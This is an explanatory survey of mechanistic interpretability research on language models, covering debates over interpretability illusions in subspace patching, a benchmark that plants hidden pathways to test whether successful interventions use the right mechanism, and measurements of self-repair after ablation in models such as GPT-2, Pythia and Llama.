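Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, while patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues took out the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. They ran a similar test on the residual-stream direction. Every direction in the stream is visible to at least one later component, so they instead took out the part that the name mover heads' query matrices ignore, and the direction kept its effect. They also found that, among all the heads and MLP layers, only the S-inhibition heads wrote different amounts along this direction depending on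 the order of the names. They think the model really uses this direction.

In their most informative control, they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. They trained a direction in the random layer's hidden units, patched along it, and added the resulting change in that layer's output to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference more than patching the real MLP did. Random weights contain nothing learned about names, so the success of the patch depends mainly on where the layer sits in the network. Patching a larger subspace had the same problem. Patching 100 dimensions of the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62%, but by only 17% once they separated the disconnected and connected parts of each direction.

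*Whose Effect Is It?* also points out that, in the table, the trained direction has a larger effect than the whole activation at both locations. One of these is the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues accept the direction as genuine. A patch that has a larger effect than the whole activation may therefore deserve suspicion, but the larger effect alone doesn't show that the patch works through a dormant pathway.

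### Facts and fact editing

Makelov and colleagues repeated the search in GPT2-XL for facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching it would replace one answer with the other, for example "Paris" with "Rome". The patches often succeeded, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Patching the whole MLP activation also had almost no effect.

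The result helps explain an earlier finding that ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing one MLP layer, can do so even in layers that do not appear to store the fact. ROME adds a matrix $ab^\top$ to the MLP's output matrix $W_{out}$, which adds $(b^\top x)\,a$ to the layer's output for a hidden activation $x$. Makelov and colleagues found that an intervention along one direction $v$, which adds $-(v^\top x)\,W_{out}v$, closely approximates this edit in layers 20 to 35. Without the null-space part of $v$, the approximation raised the new answer's probability by less than a thousandth of the largest possible increase.

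An edit is supposed to change the model, so using a dormant pathway does no harm. But a successful edit to a layer does not show that the model stored the fact there.

Makelov and colleagues expect directions of this kind in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The signal will usually show up in the hidden units, and some hidden direction will usually write along the signal through the output matrix. They find it implausible that every such layer takes part in every task whose signal passes it. They advise researchers to run DAS on the residual stream and to check what role a direction plays as well as how it changes the output.

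### The objection that nothing here is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". Their main argument is that the activations produced by real inputs vary along directions that need not be orthogonal to the null-space of the next matrix. A direction that tracks a feature well will therefore usually have some null-space part, and removing that part will usually weaken the patch. Ordinary patches of whole activations also change the null-space part. On this view, a patch that depends on the null-space reveals something true about how the network represents information, and a good method should be able to find it.

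They support the argument with the network whose hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$. Everyone agrees that its signal is carried by the last number, which is the direction (0, 0, 1). This direction splits into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ using only the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The patch loses 80% of its effect, so the test that Makelov and colleagues applied to GPT-2 would reject the correct direction.

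The size of that loss depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the subspace that the remainder spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the loss, but in this network it removes the loss, and the output is 5. The rescaled test is still no more useful here, because the mixture of the disconnected and dormant numbers also passes with an output of 5. The network's output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer, and every remainder points along it. The example shows that the test can fail to separate a genuine direction from a spurious one, but it is weaker evidence about GPT-2's MLP layers, whose output depends on up to 768 directions.

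The reply also questions what counts as the correct description of a network. An identity function can compute $x$ or $x - x + x$, and no experiment on inputs and outputs can tell these apart. Rotating the hidden layer of the three-number network gives an equivalent network in which the supposedly illusory direction carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues make the same observation in an appendix and call the distinction artificial for that network. They argue that the corresponding rotation in a transformer would have to mix the MLP's hidden units with the residual stream, and that there are good reasons to treat these as separate because heads and MLP layers tend to do different jobs.

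Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak:

- **IOI.** Patching the MLP direction switched the answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model itself answers correctly 91.6% of the time. They read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own replication, DAS reached 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP.
- **The metric.** A percentage decrease in the logit difference can look large while the behaviour hardly changes. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%.
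- **Facts.** Makelov and colleagues trained each factual direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only implement "return the other prompt's answer", and it would probably not work for any other fact.

The criticism of the factual experiments is strong. The numerical example about the metric is less relevant to the IOI result, because GPT-2 starts with a logit difference of about 3.3 there, which makes the correct name about 27 times as likely as the other. A 47% decrease in the logit difference reduces that ratio to roughly 6. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the position signal and three read it, so they would not expect one component to switch the answer by itself.

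Both sides make concessions. Makelov and colleagues say that they have no definition of the true mechanism, and that a given MLP layer might contain two directions that carry the signal and cancel each other out, though they think this is unlikely to be common. They present DAS in the residual stream as a success. Wu and colleagues call the paper extremely valuable, acknowledge that their own accuracy measure has limitations, and agree that directions of this kind will be common in MLP layers. The two groups also overlap. Makelov and colleagues thank Geiger for helping to write parts of their paper, and the reference list of *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) includes him as an author of their paper's conference version.

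It is mostly settled that the MLP's hidden units contain a direction that can influence the answer. The claim that GPT-2 uses this direction to keep track of the names is harder to defend. The random-weight experiment is strong evidence against it, and Wu and colleagues do not discuss that experiment.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) avoids this problem by dividing the residual stream into subspaces that share as little information as possible, instead of searching for those with the largest patching effect. This criterion would rule out the diagonal direction in the two-number example, because on natural inputs the value along that direction determines the value along the other diagonal.

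### Planting pathways to get a known answer

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches work for the right reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a September preprint, Liu and Chen (2026) plant hidden pathways in Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B to create cases where the answer is known. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. The benchmark has two tasks. In subject-verb agreement, the model has to continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". In the gender task, it has to continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" rather than "she".

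Each pathway consists of 24 units in a layer two or four layers after the patched one. A unit computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top \tilde x - b),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the normalised input to that layer's MLP at the last token, $u$ is a direction, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the largest value of $u^\top\tilde x$ on any benchmark prompt. Every unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes the later layer beyond its usual range along $u$ switches the unit on.

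They used four families of pathways, which differ in where the units send their output:

- **Silent** pathways add new units that write directly to the scores of particular tokens.
- **Hijack** pathways send extra input to one existing MLP neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- **Distributed** pathways spread the extra input over 64 such neurons.
- **In-range** pathways spread it over 128 neurons and clip each one to the range it has on the benchmark prompts, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

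Silent, hijack and distributed pathways are *unit-visible*, since at least one unit takes a value outside its natural range.

Liu and Chen label an intervention by running it once with the planted pathways switched on and once with them off. An intervention succeeds if the model gives the answer that belongs to the source prompt. If it succeeds but the answer flips when the pathways are off, they call it a *wrong-mechanism success*. Their broader label, *pathway-dominated*, covers any intervention in which the pathways supply more than half of the logit difference.

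### Natural-looking activations and wrong mechanisms

Liu and Chen tested whether wrong-mechanism successes can be identified by how far the patched activation lies from natural ones. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success lies farther from natural activations than a randomly chosen other success. Chance is 0.5, and a lower value means that wrong-mechanism successes tend to lie closer to natural activations than the other successes do.

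On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the local principal-component distance both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. Neither exceeded 0.62 on either task. Activations that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than those that worked through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change is enough to change the model's decision through a planted pathway, while working through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. Grant and colleagues' practical test, which adds the unnatural part of an edit to other natural activations, scored between 0.23 and 0.87.

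The distances are better at identifying pathway-dominated cases among all interventions, including those that failed, where they score 0.53 to 0.84. But researchers mostly draw conclusions from interventions that work, and among these the distances identify such cases poorly.

### What DAS finds when a shortcut exists

Liu and Chen trained DAS on a model that contained the planted pathways, and it often found them. For the three unit-visible families, the table shows the share of successful DAS interventions that were pathway-dominated.

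| Model | Gender task | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

Liu and Chen attribute the low shares for GPT-2 on verb agreement to a strong natural signal, which makes a shortcut less useful in training.

These results bear on the reply by Wu and colleagues, who took the low accuracy of the MLP direction in the IOI task as a sign that DAS had found nothing. On the gender task in GPT-2, DAS with unit-visible pathways succeeded on 87 to 91% of prompt pairs not seen in training, mostly through the planted units, so high accuracy on new examples does not rule out that DAS is using the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen also patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS. This avoids the null-space of an MLP's output matrix, but the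 later layers may still contain pathways that only an intervention activates. We can't estimate from this experiment how often they do, because Liu and Chen made their pathways easy to exploit, with a push of one natural standard deviation past the threshold changing the logit difference by about 3.

They also trained a *restricted* form of DAS, which could not use the 32 highest-variance directions or the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. If those directions hold the whole natural signal, any success must come from something other than that signal. In GPT-2, restricted DAS still succeeded on 12 to 26% of gender examples with unit-visible pathways, and all of these successes were pathway-dominated.

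One remedy is to penalise DAS during training for unusual activity in later layers. For each later MLP layer, Liu and Chen measure how far the activation lies from the subspace occupied by natural activations with the intended answer. They add five times the average relative distance to the training objective. In GPT-2 on the gender task, the penalty lowered the success rate of unrestricted DAS from 94–98% to 87–89%, but it cut the share of successes that were pathway-dominated from at least 98.5% to under 5%.

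The penalty did much less for restricted DAS. The success rate fell from 66% to 17% for hijack pathways, but only from 52.5% to 41% for silent ones and from 34.5% to 30% for distributed ones, and 92 to 100% of the remaining successes came through the planted units. The penalty can steer training toward the natural mechanism when that mechanism is available, but a success under the penalty does not prove that the intervention used it. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only on GPT-2, with patches at layer 2 and pathways at layer 4.

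### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), needs no labels and can run on an ordinary model. It tests how much of a decision depends on later neurons taking values that they don't take in natural runs with the same answer. For every later MLP neuron, the researcher records the range that covers 99.8% of its values on natural prompts with a given answer. After an intervention, the researcher reruns the model and forces each neuron back into the range that belongs to the answer the intervention produced. If $LD$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $LD_\Pi$ the logit difference with the neurons held in range, the score is

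$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_\Pi)\big)}{\mathrm{median}_x\,|LD(x)|},$$

where the median runs over natural prompts. Suppose a patch produces a logit difference of 5, which falls to 1 when the neurons are held in range, and natural prompts typically have a logit difference of 4. The HPC is then 1, so the out-of-range activity supplied as much of the decision as a whole natural margin.

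Among successful interventions, HPC identified the unit-visible wrong-mechanism ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. The silent family is an easy case, because forcing the planted units back to zero is almost the same operation that Liu and Chen used to make the labels. In-range pathways are harder, and on the three larger models the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

A variant first projects each layer's activation onto a flat patch fitted to its 30 nearest natural activations, which can correct unusual combinations of ordinary values. It raised the AUROC on in-range pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and for verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. On the gender task, the AUROC was only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B.

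### Models without planted pathways

Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the four models as released, and added the IOI task for three of them. They counted a success as suspicious if its HPC exceeded 1. For patches of whole activations, mean-difference patches, and DAS with or without random directions mixed in, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any combination of model and task.

Restricted DAS results varied by model. In Pythia-6.9B, when Liu and Chen excluded only the single direction with the most variance and the ordinary DAS direction, restricted DAS succeeded on 24 to 33% of examples on average. None of these 2,232 successes was suspicious. Liu and Chen think the natural signal probably extends beyond a few directions. This fits the view of Wu and colleagues that a successful direction in an unexpected place may be part of how the network represents a feature.

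Only Qwen2.5-7B produced a notable group of candidates. On verb agreement, 49 of 154 successes were suspicious when Liu and Chen excluded one high-variance direction, and 47 of 155 when they excluded four, about 30% in both cases. With 32 excluded, 2 of 55 were suspicious. On the gender task, 10 of 71 were suspicious with one excluded and 8 of 69 with four. Restricted DAS succeeded on only about 6% of the verb-agreement examples with one or four directions excluded, so the suspicious cases are a small fraction of all attempts. All the suspicious cases from the runs with one or four exclusions occurred at the last token in layer 20 and involved normally active neurons that the patch drove outside their usual range. Without a planted pathway to switch off, Liu and Chen cannot confirm that the model reached these answers by a mechanism it doesn't otherwise use.

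The low rates for ordinary interventions are reassuring only about unit-visible pathways. As a positive control, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways. It flagged 80 to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes for the unit-visible families but at most 2.6% for the in-range family. Pathways made of unusual combinations of ordinary values could therefore be common in real models, and these counts would miss them. HPC also holds only the last token's MLP neurons in range, so it doesn't cover pathways through attention heads or other positions. In the two largest models, Liu and Chen checked only every second MLP layer.

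Some of the scores are also unstable. When they reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code and seed on a different GPU, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and one detector's AUROC changed by 0.21. They therefore report averages over many configurations.

HPC is itself an intervention, and later layers can compensate for the activity it removes, which is a form of self-repair. When they do, the logit difference falls by less than the pathway contributed, and the score is too low. Liu and Chen warn that compensation can also make the score too high, and they consider this a particular problem for the Qwen candidates.

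## What is self-repair, and how much of an ablation's effect does it hide?

When an intervention removes part of a computation, later components receive a different input, and some of them change their outputs to offset the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair*. It lasts only for that forward pass, leaves the network's weights unchanged, and can make an important component look unimportant. Self-repair can distort Hidden-Pathway Contribution, and it is a problem for every kind of ablation.

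### Backup name mover heads

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether their account of the IOI task in GPT-2 small was complete. They mean-ablated all three name mover heads at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, which would take the average from 3.56 to about 3.4. If those heads were the only ones that copy the correct name into the output, removing them should have destroyed the last step of the algorithm.

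Wang and colleagues then repeated their path-patching experiment on the ablated model. Heads that had added a little to the logit difference before were now its main contributors. They took the eight strongest that did not already belong to another class and named them *backup name mover heads*. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name mover heads. The others vary, and one mostly copies the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Part of the compensation came from two *negative* name mover heads, which normally lower the score of the name they attend to. After the ablation they lowered it less, and one of them began to raise it.

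The discovery exposed a weakness in the faithfulness test. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and needs only one of them to do a task. Either circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, so a researcher who finds one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score and miss the other. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of *completeness*. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, and let $K$ be any set of heads inside the circuit $C$. For every choice of $K$, removing $K$ from the circuit should have about the same result as removing it from the full model $M$, so the gap

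$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

should be small. In the example with two identical circuits, removing the one that the researcher found leaves nothing in $C$, while $M$ continues to work.

The 26-head IOI circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference, and a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1. But the simpler circuit failed the completeness test when Wang and colleagues removed whole classes of heads. The 26-head circuit passed that test but failed a harder one, in which a search for the worst set $K$ of heads to remove found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Even with the backup heads, the circuit leaves out components that matter once others are missing.

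A replication gives a better idea of how much the backup heads hide. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the same three name mover heads on their own IOI prompts. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they repeated the removal with the backup heads held at their outputs from the normal run, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The total drop was then about 0.85 instead of 0.28, so the backup heads' response had hidden two-thirds of it.

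The two-thirds estimate is probably too low. When Gong and colleagues held fixed a different set of eight heads, which their own method had selected, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. The backup heads' contribution had also grown by 1.11, but undoing that growth lowered the logit difference by only about half as much. Apart from the final normalisation, the logit difference is a sum of contributions, so something else must have offset part of this second intervention too.

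The name "backup" is also slightly misleading, because these heads already added 0.57 to the logit difference in the normal run. Rushing and Nanda report that, on more general text, the heads sometimes move names without any ablation.

### The hydra effect in a larger model

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, and IOI is a narrow task. McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, built and trained like DeepMind's Chinchilla models. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. For the fact that Honus Wagner professionally played baseball, the prompt stops just before "baseball".

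For every layer and prompt, they compared two measures of the layer's importance: its direct effect on the logit of the model's most likely next token, and the total effect on that logit of resample-ablating the layer at the last token. For the ablation, they replaced the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, because the result varied considerably from one replacement to another. On average, the replacements reduced the layer's direct effect to about zero.

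McGrath and colleagues expected ablating a layer to have at least as large an effect as the layer's direct effect, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the ablation's effect was smaller. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in late layers.

To find out why, they ablated one layer and recalculated the direct effect of every other layer. In their examples, attention layer 20 contributed much more after they ablated an earlier attention layer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this behaviour the hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally push down the logit of the most likely token, pushed it down less after the ablation.

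McGrath and colleagues add up all of these changes in what they call the *compensatory effect*. If they ablate attention layer $k$ of a model with $L$ layers, it is

$$CE_k=\sum_{l=k+1}^{L}\Delta DE(a^l)+\sum_{l=k}^{L}\Delta DE(m^l),$$

where $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers at depth $l$, and $\Delta DE$ is a layer's direct effect in the ablated run minus its direct effect in the normal run. The second sum starts at $k$ because the MLP at the same depth comes after the attention layer. Suppose the ablated layer added 2 to the logit. If a later attention layer then increases its contribution from 0.3 to 1.1, and an MLP layer's contribution changes from −1.0 to −0.4, the compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. The logit falls by only 0.6.

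McGrath and colleagues calculated the direct and compensatory effects for every layer on every prompt and fitted a straight line for each layer. The relationship was strong in the middle of the network. Early layers have almost no direct effect for later layers to replace, although ablating them does a lot of damage, and the last layers have few layers after them to compensate. At layer 23, the fit explained 92% of the variance, which measures how predictable the compensation was, not how complete. They estimate that in the middle layers, where the effects are strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit, so an ablation there would show only about 30% of the layer's direct effect. At every layer past 13 the slope was below 1, so on average the ablations still did some damage.

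The 92% also has less to do with one attention layer replacing another than the name "hydra effect" suggests. Attention layers accounted for more of the compensation early in the network, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers that pushed the top token down less after the ablation.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a drastic edit, and factual prompts are a small part of what a language model processes. Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated individual heads on ordinary text. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B and a million tokens from The Pile, the dataset on which that model was trained, and they repeated it with other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. For each head they measured

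$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta DE_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. The replacement output comes from unrelated text and usually has a direct effect close to zero. The change in direct effect is therefore about minus the original direct effect.

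In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The table lists other possible cases.

| Head's direct effect | Change in logit | Self-repair | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No net compensation |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial compensation |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the correct token scores higher after the ablation |
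| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Later components also do worse ("downstream breakage") |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial compensation for a head that lowered the correct token's logit |

Self-repair in this sense is the total effect of the ablation minus its direct effect. Because it is a net figure, it can miss repair that offsets the loss of an indirect effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly and another 0.3 by supplying information to a later head. If the total drop after ablating it is 0.5, the formula gives a self-repair of zero, although other components must have made up 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call the focus on direct effects a strong limitation. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI task, for example, matter mainly for the information they supply to the name mover heads, and the formula would count the loss of that information as breakage.

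Unlike McGrath and colleagues' compensatory effect, which counts only changes in later layers, Rushing and Nanda's formula also counts changes in the final normalisation. This explains why they found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention or MLP layer can react to the ablation.

On average over the million tokens, removing many of the heads harmed the model's predictions less than their direct effects would suggest. A head usually has a large direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so Rushing and Nanda also looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest. On these tokens, many heads in the later layers of every model they plotted showed self-repair, though the amount varied widely. Self-repair was rarely complete, and most ablations still did some harm.

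### How noisy the effect is

The averages hide large differences between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. For the other two, there was no clear relationship between how much the head contributed and how much removing it hurt the model's predictions. One of these two often had large direct effects, which may mean that later components replaced nearly all of its contribution. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the head's direct effect, and the model did better without the head.

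Rushing and Nanda conclude that a rule such as "later components restore 70% of the direct effect of every late head" is false, so a researcher can't correct an ablation result by dividing it by 0.3. Their conclusion is consistent with the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found, which is an average for whole layers in the middle of one model on factual prompts.

Some of the variation probably comes from the measurement. The plots for individual tokens show the head's original direct effect but not the replacement's. That effect is near zero on average, but on a given token, an output from unrelated text may raise or lower the correct word's logit. McGrath and colleagues had averaged over 15 replacements to reduce this kind of noise.

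Rushing and Nanda found it hard to interpret self-repair as a percentage of the direct effect, because the percentage can become very large when the direct effect is small. If self-repair is 0.3 on two tokens and the head's direct effect is 0.5 on one and 0.01 on the other, the percentages are 60% and 3,000%, which average 1,530%. When they needed a percentage, they kept only the top 2% of tokens and limited each value to between 0 and 100%. The limits introduce bias, since values of −200% and 200% average zero but become 0 and 100% after limiting, which average 50%. Rushing and Nanda treat the results as evidence that an effect exists, not as precise estimates.

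### Later measurements

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applied Rushing and Nanda's formula to an IOI name mover head, the tenth head in layer 9, while training the model further on the IOI task. It reports that self-repair of this head rose roughly linearly with further training until a sudden shift. The formula gives self-repair in logits rather than as a proportion, so the rise could partly reflect a growing contribution from the head itself.

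*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found compensation in Pythia, OPT and Llama models. The experiments did not remove an equal contribution from each model, so they do not show which family compensates more. In Pythia-410M, ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier in the text) were removed one at a time, and the net response of the backup heads grew with each removal. Another group of heads, which normally lower the scores of copied words, did so less and less. By the tenth removal this suppression had almost disappeared, so removing more heads could have reduced it only slightly further.

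The most orderly results come from *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), which tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and the statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons step by step from their values on one statement to their values on its partner, and measured how the contributions of 81 later units changed.

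For 68 of the 81 units, the contribution changed in proportion to the size of the edit. Of these, 52 offset the loss and 16 added to it. The ratio is weak evidence about the models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units that write words related to truth and falsity. Straight lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at two intermediate settings fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

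Ahmad and colleagues find a much more regular pattern than Rushing and Nanda did, and they dispute the claim that self-repair follows no simple rule. They suggest that an ordinary ablation changes a component by a different amount on each prompt, which would make a regular response look irregular. But they tested only one task, at a single token, and scaled each edit to the pair of statements, so their results don't show that self-repair would be equally regular across a million tokens of ordinary text.

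### Why circuit discovery may survive self-repair

Researchers often use ablation to sort components into those that belong to a circuit and those that don't. Rushing and Nanda argue that partial self-repair does limited harm to this kind of work. Component importance is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few components matter a great deal and most hardly matter. Suppose four components contribute 3, 1, 0.02 and 0.01 to a logit, and a researcher keeps those whose ablation lowers the logit by more than 0.1. If self-repair hides 70% of every effect, the measured drops are 0.9, 0.3, 0.006 and 0.003, and the researcher still keeps the same two components.

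This argument supports using ablation to identify which components belong to a circuit, but not to measure how much each one contributes. It also depends on self-repair being partial and reasonably even. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge two weak points. Compensation can be complete, or more than complete, on narrow sets of prompts, which circuit researchers usually use. In the original IOI experiment, requiring a 10% drop would have excluded all three name mover heads as a group. Uneven compensation can also change which borderline components are kept. With a cutoff of 0.1, a head that contributes 0.3 falls below the cutoff if self-repair hides 70% of its effect, while a head that contributes 0.15 passes if nothing compensates for its loss. McGrath and colleagues suspect that more important components are also more likely to be robust to ablation, in which case self-repair would shrink the large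 effects on which the argument relies.

Self-repair can also make a search that removes components one after another keep the wrong ones. Take the two-component network in which A writes 2 to the logit and B writes 2 minus A's output. Removing A first leaves the logit unchanged, because B then writes 2, so the search discards A. Removing B would now lower the logit by 2, so the search keeps B. The resulting circuit, B alone, reproduces the logit exactly, although B contributes nothing in the normal run. If the search starts with B, it discards B and correctly keeps A. McGrath and colleagues, who discovered the hydra effect while trying to automate ablation studies, point out that the total effect of removing a component does not fully reflect how the intact network works. They add that compensation is usually below 100%, so an automated search can still get some signal from ablations.

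Backups can also escape detection. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup which is completely inactive in the normal run can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of it on the intact model, including its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. A heavy tail doesn't help here, because the backup's measured importance is zero. In GPT-2 small, where the backup heads are partly active, ranking heads by their individual ablation effects still identified the eight backups with an AUROC of only 0.60. The ranking improved greatly when Gong and colleagues compared each head's effect before and after removing the name mover heads.

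## Is self-repair part of the model's normal computation or a side effect of ablating?

When Rushing and Nanda first found self-repair, they assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally. They became more cautious after tracing part of the effect to the final normalisation, which only rescales the residual stream and can't supply the information that the ablated head carried. Other parts of the effect come from later neurons and heads, some of which take over the ablated component's function, while others only stop counteracting its output.

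### The final normalisation

The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale $S$, which is proportional to the stream's length after centring. If an ablation shortens the stream, the scale falls to $S'$, and dividing by this smaller number moves every logit further from zero.

The effect is easiest to isolate in the last attention layer of a Pythia model. Pythia's attention and MLP layers at the same depth read the same input, so no other component reads the output of a head in the last layer. Let $r$ be the final stream, $u$ the direction that raises the correct token's logit, and $\Delta h$ the change in the head's output. The logit is $u\cdot r/S$ before the ablation and $u\cdot(r+\Delta h)/S'$ after it. The change in the head's direct effect, which Rushing and Nanda measure with the original scale, is $\Delta DE = u\cdot\Delta h/S$. The new logit is therefore $(S/S')(\text{logit}+\Delta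 DE)$, and subtracting the old one gives

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE .$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. A small change in scale matters because it multiplies the whole logit, which is usually far larger than one head's contribution. At a ratio of about 1.034 the logit stays the same, and above that, ablating a helpful head raises it.

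A higher logit for the correct token doesn't always mean a better prediction. At a ratio of 1.02, a token's 10-logit lead over another grows by 0.2. A wrong token's lead over the correct one grows in the same proportion.

Ablations usually shorten the stream because the outputs of different components tend to point in similar directions. Suppose the stream has length 100 and one head contributes a vector of length 5. If that vector points along the stream, removing it leaves a length of 95, and the ratio of the original length to the new one is 1.05. If it is at right angles to the rest of the stream, removing it leaves 99.9 and a ratio of 1.001. A replacement output from unrelated text is unlikely to point along the stream, so it doesn't restore the lost length.

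Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M that shows the effect well, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive.

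Across models, normalisation offset very roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens, with the percentage for each token capped as before. Rushing and Nanda also describe the figure as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If removing a head with a direct effect of 1 triggers repair of 0.6, and normalisation contributes 0.3, then normalisation offsets 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the repair. In an appendix, they offer another possible reading, that normalisation offsets more than the head's whole direct effect in about 30% of cases and little in the rest.

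Other experiments attribute a smaller share of self-repair to normalisation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports that when ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL were set to zero on the IOI task, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits, about 0.14 of them through normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. Their edits swapped in values from matched statements, which need not reduce the residual stream's norm. Normalisation's contribution therefore seems to depend heavily on what the researcher removes and what replaces it.

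### Neurons that stop cancelling a signal

Some later components normally subtract part of what earlier ones write. When an ablation removes the earlier signal, they subtract less, which Rushing and Nanda call *anti-erasure*. Suppose component P adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron N responds to P by adding $-0.7x$. Ablating P removes $x$, but N also stops subtracting $0.7x$, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The other $0.7x$ counts as self-repair, although no other component has taken over P's function.

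This works only if N responds to P itself. If an earlier component drives both, N keeps subtracting after P is ablated, and there is no repair.

McGrath and colleagues had seen this behaviour in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. They resample-ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, selected the tokens on which that layer compensated most, and picked the neuron that compensated most for each token. Most of these neurons lowered the correct token's logit in the normal run and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole nearly always raised it.

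A few neurons can account for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that contributed most offset at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of the selected cases. Different neurons contribute on different prompts. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of the tokens.

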